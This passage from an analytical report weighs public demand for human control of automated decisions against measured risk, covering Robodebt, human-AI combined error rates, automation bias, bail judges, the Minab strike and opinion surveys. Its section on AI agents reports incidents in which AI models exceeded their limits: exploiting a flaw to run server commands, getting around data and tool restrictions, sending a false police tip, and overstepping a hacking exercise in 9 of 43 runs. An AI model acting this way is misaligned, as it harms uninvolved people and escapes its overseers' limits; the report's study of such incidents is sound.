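Evidence of the fault was available early. Tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The Royal Commission records that the public was criticizing the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, yet the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. An agency that only corrects the individual case after each successful appeal learns nothing about its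 error rate. Checking a few hundred randomly selected debts against payslips would be enough to reveal a fault this common.

### AI agents acting on their own

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps without a person directing each one, for example by opening websites and filling in forms. The second step of the comparison can't be completed for agents, because nobody has a settled human baseline. Developers' reports from 2026 show what kinds of harm occur, but not how often.

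On October 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions its Claude models took on real websites. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

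In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and sent a false tip about having seen someone near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or buying anything, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

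The harm was small, but Anthropic took 72 days to notice. That delay affects the estimate because a count of incidents includes only those that somebody has found. In an earlier investigation, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems, then discovered a fourth that the search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing of similar severity.

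A useful risk estimate would divide the four incidents by the number of times a model could have caused such harm, for instance because it had internet access and had met an obstacle. Anthropic hasn't published that number for these incidents or for the cases in its October report. Dividing by all 481 million transcripts gives less than one incident per 100 million, but that total is the wrong denominator because Anthropic deliberately searched very widely. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look.

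A third report, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), does give a clear denominator. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on. According to the report, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, with a plausible range of about 10% to 36%. The figure comes from a hacking test with the safeguards that protect ordinary users switched off, so it can't be used to estimate the risk from an agent that books flights.

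Such figures also go out of date quickly. When Anthropic recreated one of the earlier incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company acknowledges that it is uncertain whether simulated results predict behavior on the real internet.

A human baseline would require people to do the same work. A company could pay web testers to perform example tasks on the same pages under the same instructions, and count how often they submitted false information or got around a fee. Probably few testers would send the police an invented murder tip, but more might take data from behind a badly protected paywall.

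Even then, the analyst would have to account for how many tasks agents do. Suppose a person causes a harmful incident once in 10,000 tasks and does 5,000 tasks a year, while an agent causes one in 100,000 but does 10 million. The agent is ten times safer per task but causes 100 incidents a year, while the person causes one every two years. If the agent replaces 2,000 people who would have done the same tasks, harm falls from 1,000 incidents a year to 100. If nobody would otherwise have done more than 90% of its tasks, harm rises.

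The developer currently does most of the incident counting. Conrad Stosz, who works at the AI oversight lab Transluce, welcomed the October disclosure but said it underlined the need for independent verification, Bot Mutiny reports. A government could start by requiring a measure of exposure, which IIHS lacks for most robotaxi companies. For agents, the developer would report how many tasks of each type they carried out on live systems, how it searched for incidents, and how many it found.

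## Estimating whether a human check lowers the risk

Most people who demand human control want to add a person to the process rather than remove the machine. Two thirds of the answers in the Swiss survey by Baumann, Urman and colleagues combined a human with an AI system. To judge such a demand, a government needs to know the combined error, the error rate when a machine proposes a decision and a human may override it. This can't be calculated from the separate error rates of the human and the machine, because it also depends on which outputs the human overrides.

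### The combined error

Take a yes-or-no decision in which the machine is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer overrides a share h of the wrong outputs and a share f of the right ones. Since there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output corrects it and overriding a right output spoils it. The errors that remain are the wrong outputs the reviewer lets through, e(1 − h), and the right outputs the reviewer spoils, (1 − e)f:

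combined error = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The machine alone has an error rate of e, so the check helps only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than he spoils:

e × h > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a program gets 10% of cases wrong, and a reviewer overrides 40% of its wrong outputs and 5% of its right ones. In 1,000 cases, he corrects 40 of the 100 errors but spoils 45 of the 900 right outputs. The combined error rate is 10.5%, slightly worse than the program alone, even though he is eight times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. If he overrides only 3% of the right outputs, he spoils 27 and the combined error rate falls to 8.7%. His review leaves the error rate unchanged if he overrides 4.4% of the right outputs (40 / 900).

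False overrides matter so much because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. As the machine improves, that ratio grows, so the same reviewer is more likely to do harm. In the table, h stays at 40% and f at 3%.

| Machine's error rate | Combined error | Highest f at which the check does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 8.7% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| 2% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
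| 1% | 3.6% | 0.4% |

This reviewer adds more errors than he corrects once the machine's error rate drops below about 7%. If the machine errs 1% of the time, he more than triples the number of errors. A real reviewer might notice that the machine had improved and override it less often, which would lower both h and f. An agency that upgrades its program therefore has to measure both again.

A check can also reduce risk while increasing the number of errors, if the errors it corrects are worse than the ones it causes. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are all refusals of a benefit, and the reviewer overrides 5% of the correct ones. He reverses 40 wrongful refusals and pays 45 people who don't qualify. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the total harm falls from 100 × 3 = 300 to 60 × 3 + 45 = 225.

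The formula overstates the benefit of human review when there are more than two possible answers, because a reviewer who rejects a wrong output can replace it with another wrong one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people took over 122 test questions on which an AI had low confidence. Those who saw the AI's suggestions adopted 77% of the right ones and 61% of the wrong ones. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

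### What happens when people and AI decide together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing what the AI proposed. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64, where g is a version of d corrected for small samples) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

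The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One team used the same experimental design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so adding a person to the AI raised the error rate from 27% to 31%.

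Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this directly. If true, this would weaken the case for human checks, since agencies usually automate a decision because the machine does better than people.

The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* on generative AI, which produces text or images. It covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and hardly any of the studies overlap with the earlier ones. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Also, AI agents found and read the papers, and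 the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, because the results agree with the earlier analysis, the loss is probably not limited to older systems.

A person and an AI working together should be compared with whichever of them would otherwise decide alone. If a law requires a person to decide, the comparison is with a person working alone, and giving that person an AI usually helps. If an agency already lets a program decide alone, the comparison is with the program, and adding a person has more often reduced accuracy.

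### Override rates among doctors

You can't tell from averages whether reviewers miss too many errors or change too many right answers to wrong ones. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) includes counts from seven medical studies that we can use to calculate h and f. In each study, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The table shows four of the studies.

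| Task | AI alone wrong (e) | Doctors override wrong answers (h) | Doctors override right answers (f) | Doctors with AI wrong | Doctors alone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 19.8% | 66% | 20% | 22.7% | 23.7% |
| Heart rhythms | 30.0% | 29% | 17% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 27.1% | 42% | 5.5% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Spinal X-rays | 22.2% | 86% | 11% | 11.8% | 21.2% |

The knee specialists caught two thirds of the AI's errors but still did worse than the AI alone, because they also rejected a fifth of its right answers. The endoscopists caught fewer errors but rarely rejected a right answer, so their check helped. In all seven studies, doctors with AI did better than doctors alone, but they beat the AI alone in only three. These rates may not apply in hospitals, because five of the seven studies used a simulated AI and the spinal study had only 12 X-rays.

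An agency can measure h and f for its own reviewers by mixing cases with known answers into their normal work. With 200 wrong outputs and 1,000 right ones, it could estimate an h of 40% to within about 7 percentage points and an f of 3% to within about 1 point. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are tests, and the test errors should be about as rare as real ones, since people who keep finding errors may look harder for the next one.

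### Judges who override risk scores

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines real pretrial decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where judges see a risk score for each defendant and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

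A judge who overrides the algorithm may want to release more people than its designers did, so an override is not necessarily a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, for example, they estimated how many of the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again if released. Some of those 80 were in jail, so the researchers could not observe what they would have done. Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, they relied on the chance assignment of similar defendants to more lenient judges.

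The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records, so their advantage probably came from information it didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant accused of a violent crime while on release. These extra detentions made no detectable difference to misconduct.

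The estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm depends heavily on how one fills in the missing outcomes. It could be anywhere from 0% to 98% if one simply assumes that the jailed defendants would all have behaved well or all have behaved badly. The random assignment of judges narrows this range considerably, and several versions of the estimate gave similar results. In the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, by contrast, the judge made more accurate decisions than the risk score alone would have. A court should test its own judges and its own score before choosing which makes the final decision.

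Public pressure doesn't seem to make human checks work better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a reelection vote, judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain a defendant, but defendants' misconduct changed little.

### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. It lowers h, and in the extreme case the human signs off on every output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

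| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers accepted many wrong suggestions. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers made its suggestions wrong in nearly a third of the later cases, so these percentages don't estimate what would happen with a real product.

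Experience gave stronger protection in a test with real software. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, or bulging blood vessels, in the brain. Where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm in 63% of readings without the software and 23% with it. For very experienced radiologists, the figure was 63% both with and without it. There were only three radiologists at each level of experience, so the exact figures are uncertain.

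Fear of blame can have the same effect as misplaced trust. Two of the nine radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an alarm they doubted because of the possible legal consequences. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges have less to fear if someone they release on an algorithm's advice commits a crime.

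In the largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in a table, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as an emission. People who viewed AI favorably missed more errors than skeptics did, so an agency may weaken the check if it picks the staff most enthusiastic about AI as reviewers. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

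Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the program's. They rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was about the same or slightly better. More than half of the figures that counted toward the results in this test were wrong. If a program is nearly always right, rejecting fewer correct figures would matter more, and requiring people to type in a correction might improve overall accuracy.

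Reviewers sometimes trust a machine too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five senior specialists, but its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and made diagnoses worse when it was uncertain. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both were based on the same X-ray.

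Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction, unless radiologists learn to combine that prediction with their own judgment better. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided the work also had better results, though they may have differed in other ways. Sweden's MASAI trial partly divided the work by using the program to select which scans needed a second radiologist.

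A reviewer who is suspicious of the machine can still end up with worse results. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI with second readers who followed another radiologist. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader reached the right decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. But the AI had raised more false alarms than the radiologists who read first, and final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did.

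### Biased advice and biased reviewers

People often want a human check because they expect a person to notice when a program is unfair. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) tested this with 260 people who used a hiring algorithm's scores to select applicants. One group received racially biased scores. When the researchers asked, around 60% of this group had not noticed the bias. The group as a whole still changed more scores than the group that received unbiased ones, so people may correct some unfair results without recognizing the pattern. Participants with more negative attitudes toward the applicants were more likely to miss the bias.

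Reviewers' prejudices can also determine which advice they accept. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. In their study, which Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe, participants showed no general automation bias, but they were more likely to follow an algorithm's negative advice when it concerned people from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

Selective adherence means that h differs between groups. Suppose a program unfairly rejects 10% of applicants in both the majority and a minority, and makes no other errors. A recruiter reverses 60% of these errors for majority applicants but only 20% for minority applicants, and overrides 3% of correct outputs in both groups. The combined error is 6.7% for the majority and 10.7% for the minority. If a fifth of applicants belong to the minority, the average error falls from 10% to 7.5%, even though the check has made decisions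 about minority applicants slightly worse and created a gap that the program alone didn't have. An agency can detect this only by measuring h and f separately for each group.

### When a check helps

A human check is most promising when the reviewer has information the machine lacks. Clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, whereas the AI's predictions did not, and the best judges seem to have relied on facts missing from the risk score. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, payslips would have given an officer that advantage, but an officer with only the yearly total that the program used would have had no reason to object.

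A human check also works better when errors are easy to recognize. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for a Los Angeles court that handles debt cases in which the defendant never responds. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommends an answer and quotes the supporting passage from the files. Checking a quotation is much faster than searching about 55 pages for a date.

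In a trial with 66 law students, those who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes and were more accurate than students without it on nearly every requirement. They were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, and about two points less accurate on the other. Their advantage over the assistant alone could be due to chance, but they did not make the results noticeably less accurate, as reviewers often do.

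The students had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys spend about four. The court's record suggests that a hurried check can achieve little. The court had granted all 92 requests for judgment in a random sample, but Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects serious enough to require rejection. If the court introduced the assistant and then cut the time per case to two minutes, it could not count on getting the students' results.

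Reviewers need authority as well as time. The Australian tribunals that rejected income averaging could cancel the debts in the cases they heard, but the government went on applying the same rule to everyone else. For those who never appealed, h was zero. Reviewing individual cases can't contain a system-wide fault unless the reviewer can also report it to someone with the power to stop the system.

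### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, an airstrike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was American and a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg had reported that Maven, the US military's AI-assisted targeting system, recommended the site. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. If he was right, the strike met the requirement, supported by 79% of Americans in ITIF's poll, that a human always decide before any use of lethal force.

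The cause is disputed. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error to an intelligence record that nobody had properly updated after the site changed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) recounts press reports in which US officials also blame ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) notes that the US military had not officially accepted responsibility. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry's findings by late November.

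If the record was wrong and the officers had nothing else to go on, even a careful reviewer would probably have approved the target, and so might a targeting team that used no AI. If newer images or warnings were available and the officers trusted Maven's recommendation instead, this was automation bias, and a slower or more skeptical review could have saved the school. An outdated record and automation bias may both have contributed, since the record can mislead the software, and the software can then make the record look more reliable than it is. Without the inquiry's findings, we can't tell whether AI made the decision more dangerous than human targeting would have been. If a human made the final decision, that was not enough to prevent the error.

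According to The Yeshiva World, US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Both people and programs can catch an outdated record only by comparing it with newer information, such as a recent satellite image.

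## Comparing the demand with the risk

Researchers can test whether the demand for human control tracks actual risk within one field by telling people how well a human and a machine perform and seeing whether their preferences change. In these tests, people's preferences track performance fairly well. Researchers can also compare fields, to check whether people want human control more where it does more good. This evidence is much thinner, and it suggests that demand follows risk only loosely.

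### Preferences when performance is stated

Bansak and Paulson's conjoint experiment, *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, provides the most detailed evidence within one field. Between May and July 2022, 9,030 US adults each picked the decision-maker they preferred from each of ten imaginary pairs. About half considered who should decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, and the rest considered who should approve bank loans. Some participants compared two humans, some two algorithms, and some a human with an algorithm.

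Each decision-maker came with three figures, which the researchers drew at random:

- the share of defendants who commit a crime after a mistaken release, or the share of borrowers who default
- the share of low-risk White defendants wrongly jailed, or of low-risk White applicants wrongly refused
- the same share for minority defendants or applicants

The figures ranged from 10% to 50% for pretrial release and from 0% to 10% for loans. The gap between the White and minority error rates measured unfairness. Participants read that such a gap raises concerns about discrimination, but they had to calculate its size themselves. The table shows how many percentage points the share of people choosing a decision-maker changed when each figure rose by one point.

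| One-point increase in | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | −1.1 | −4.3 |
| Wrongful decisions about minorities | −0.8 | −3.6 |
| Wrongful decisions about White people | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Gap between the two groups | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The effects for loans look larger only because the loan figures covered a range a quarter as wide. Going from the worst crime rate to the best raised the share choosing a decision-maker by 44 percentage points, and going from the worst default rate to the best raised it by 43.

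Bansak and Paulson conclude that people care most about efficiency, meaning few crimes or unpaid loans, and least about equal error rates. Efficiency ranks first partly because the study split wrongful jailing into two figures, one for each group. Cutting both figures by one point was worth 1.4 points (0.8 + 0.6), more than a one-point cut in the crime rate.

The evidence that participants gave little weight to equal error rates is clearer. They valued closing a 20-point racial gap about as much as reducing both groups' rates of wrongful jailing by three points. Yet when the researchers asked them directly, 26% named equal error rates as the top priority for pretrial release, and only 20% named a low rate of wrongful jailing. People may support equality more in principle than in practice, or they may have given the answer they thought respectable. Some may not have bothered to calculate the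 gap, although participants who had more education or took longer over the survey gave it no more weight.

Participants also had a mild preference for humans. They chose judges over algorithms 53.8% to 46.2%, although the two had equally good figures on average. The human's lead was smaller for loans, at 4.3 points compared with 7.6 for judges. Bansak and Paulson calculate that most people would choose an algorithm if its crime rate were at least 8 points lower than that of an otherwise identical judge, but their results suggest that about 3.5 points should be enough. The algorithm needs another 3.8 points of support to reach 50%, and each point off its crime rate adds about 1.1 (3.8 / 1.1 ≈ 3.5).

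This average combines people with opposite views. About 40% of participants thought that real judges are both fairer than algorithms and better at preventing crime, and they chose the judge 63% of the time. Another 33% thought that algorithms are better at both, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Some participants may have doubted the figures they were shown and relied on their existing beliefs. But they stated these beliefs after making their choices, so they may also have been justifying those choices.

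In this experiment, the demand for a human tracked risk. When participants compared a human judge with an algorithm, they penalized both almost equally for the same errors, so they wanted the judge more when the judge was safer. The job seekers studied by Wang and colleagues barely adjusted their demand for a human re-review to the error rate, but they never learned how many errors the re-review would correct. People may respond to accuracy mainly when they can compare both options. If so, publishing only a program's error rate would do little to inform their demand.

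The experiment probably overstates how much accuracy matters in ordinary life. The profiles gave participants little besides performance figures to judge by, and none of the participants faced jail themselves. They also could not choose a human and an algorithm working together, which most people prefer when a survey includes that option.

### Five fields compared

Testing whether the demand for human control tracks risk across fields requires knowing both the demand and the risk in each field. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, presents a survey of 8,567 US adults from February and March 2026, in which three in four wanted to be able to take manual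 control if something went wrong.

The demand for control over AI agents is less specific. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% of Americans thought it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, and 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. Neither answer shows whether people want a person to approve each action an agent takes.

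The table sets these figures, and the closest ones for three other fields, beside the measured risk.

| Field | Demand | Measured risk | Is the demand in line with the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 75% want to be able to take manual control | Waymo's cars have 68% fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers; a weaker system crashed far more than humans | Too strong for Waymo if people want a human driver; unknown for a manual override |
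| Breast screening | 81% want both a human and AI to read medical scans in general | Radiologists with AI did at least about as well as two radiologists; the trial did not test AI alone | Unknown |
| Pretrial release | 54% choose a judge over an algorithm with equally good figures | Judges' overrides made outcomes worse in one city; a judge beat a simple risk score in one county | Too strong in the city; matched in the county |
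| Welfare automation | More than 73% want a right to deal with a real person at a benefits office | Robodebt's rule produced about 433,000 illegitimate debts, many of which an officer with payslips could have prevented | Matched for Robodebt; unknown for better programs |
| AI agents | 91% call guardrails important | Developers have found harmful incidents, but there is no general incident rate or human baseline | Unknown |

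Whether the demand for manual control of cars matches the risk depends on how people would use that control. A passenger who takes the wheel of a robotaxi may be drunk, half asleep or unable to drive, and the crash data do not show whether such passengers would prevent more crashes than they caused. The survey also asked about self-driving cars in general, not just Waymo's. It is more reasonable to want a way to take over a car whose company publishes no mileage than to want a human driver instead of Waymo's software.

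For breast screening, people want the kind of arrangement the Swedish trial found safe. But without a test of AI alone, nobody can tell whether 81% is too high. The poll also did not ask about mammograms specifically.

The conclusions about pretrial release come from applying one national preference to two places. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges' overrides raised missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. If people treated this like a 2.4-point difference in the crime rate, about 49% would choose the algorithm (46.2 + 2.4 × 1.1). A slight majority would still prefer the judge, even though that choice would be somewhat less safe. The comparison is rough because a missed hearing is less serious than a crime. In Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge was more accurate than the risk score, preferring the judge would have led to better decisions.

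Roughly three in four respondents want human control over robotaxis, and about the same share want it in benefits offices. Yet replacing Waymo's software with an average driver would cause more crashes, while an officer with the right documents could have prevented many of Robodebt's debts. This is the best evidence in the table that demand for human control does not track how much a human would help. It is still weak evidence, because the two surveys asked different questions and the Americans asked about benefits offices had not lived under Robodebt.

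A proper test would use the same question for every field and compare the answers with a measured reduction in risk. Five fields would hardly be enough. Even if ranking them by demand and by risk gave the same order except for one swapped pair of neighbors, chance would produce a relationship at least that strong, in either direction, about once in 12 tries.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists noticed mismatches between fear and measured risk long before modern AI. Paul Slovic summarized the early research in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on many characteristics, and found that the characteristics fell largely into two groups. A hazard scores high on *dread* if it seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom it harms. It scores high on *unknown risk* if it is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects.

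People wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded more. Experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths much more closely than the public's did. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why risks that experts consider minor can cause great public concern. It argues that a hazard's effects depend on how people, institutions and culture respond to it, which can strengthen or weaken public concern. The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe is a plausible example of amplification, since it received far more attention than any of the roughly 37,000 other traffic deaths in the United States in 2018.

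Robotaxis fit Slovic's description well because they are new and the passenger can't steer. Unfamiliarity may explain much of the unease about them, but it does not explain why people at ease in the car still want to be able to take over. Batur and Pendyala found that nearly 72% of people who had ridden in a self-driving car would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who had not. Part of this gap must come from braver people trying the cars first. But people who had ridden in one were just as likely as others to want manual control.

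The same theory suggests that demand might be too weak when a system is dull and looks harmless. A formula that averages someone's income over a year, for example, may cause little alarm until many people have received false debts. This is only a conjecture, and Robodebt, which used such a formula, drew heavy criticism early on. But an agency should not take a lack of protest as evidence that a program is safe.

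### How safe a self-driving car has to be

In the first of three studies in *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride from a company such as Uber would have to be for them to accept it. Half imagined a self-driving car and half a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. A report by the research organization RAND had estimated that introducing such cars, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

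People also set a higher standard for self-driving cars than for human drivers. On average, the 1,925 participants in the third study wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

One possible reason is that people overrate their own driving. Half of the participants in the first study thought that at least 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Most drivers can in fact be much safer than average if a few drivers cause most of the accidents. For example, if nine drivers have one accident each and a tenth has 11, the total would fall from 20 to 10 if all ten drove like the nine. A careful driver is also right to want more than a 10% improvement on an average that includes drunk drivers. But in the second study, which had 896 participants, half put themselves at or above the 76th percentile of all drivers, although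 only about a quarter of drivers can rank that high.

Participants who rated their own driving more highly demanded more of self-driving cars. To find out whether overconfidence causes the demand, Shariff and colleagues told half of the participants in the third study that most people overestimate their abilities. This lowered participants' ratings of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the standard they set for human drivers but had no clear effect on the one they set for self-driving cars. Overconfidence is therefore probably not the main reason for the strict standard. The correlation may come partly from the survey format, since someone who tends to pick high numbers on a 100-point scale will do so for both questions.

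The exact standards are uncertain. Participants in the second study received examples in terms of fewer deaths but answered on a different scale, as a share of drivers. The third study took place in May 2018, two months after the Tempe crash. Participants in all three studies answered questions about rides they could not take at the time.

Self-driving cars have improved a great deal since then. Waymo now reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Discomfort is still widespread, perhaps because many people have not heard these figures or do not believe a company's own statistics. People may also have had no fixed standard in mind when they gave their numbers in 2018, and may have wanted something other than a lower crash rate.

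### Experts and the public

If people demanded control because they knew little about AI, experts should want less control than the public does. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in the second half of 2024.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
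| Are highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Are highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Are highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

Experts were far more hopeful, yet they were just as likely to want more control. People can evidently expect AI to do good overall and still want a say in how others use it on them. This is evidence against the idea that better information would end the demand. However, "more control" in one's own life could mean being able to switch off a phone feature, so the answers don't show that experts want a human to decide about loans or bail. The experts had also all presented or published at AI conferences and chosen to reply, so they may differ from others in their field.

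*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), a smaller survey, found more pessimism in both groups. In 2025, Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 people who research or build AI and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. Among the public, 83% said AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of the practitioners. They recruited participants through university email lists, social media and personal contacts, so the percentages are weak evidence about either group as a whole, but the gap is in the same direction as in the American survey.

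*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study in which American voters considered AI risks to society more likely and more harmful than experts did. Such comparisons can't establish which group is right about the risk, because nobody can yet check the forecasts against outcomes. For automated bail decisions or mammogram readings, measured error rates are better evidence than the opinion of someone who builds language models.

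Experts also disagree about which AI risks matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from several countries, who each chose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists, followed by the centralization of power at 23.5%. Relying too much on AI, or using it unsafely, ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth when experts in each area rated severity. The experts' top concerns resemble those of the American public, which worries more about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own.

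### What an average error rate leaves out

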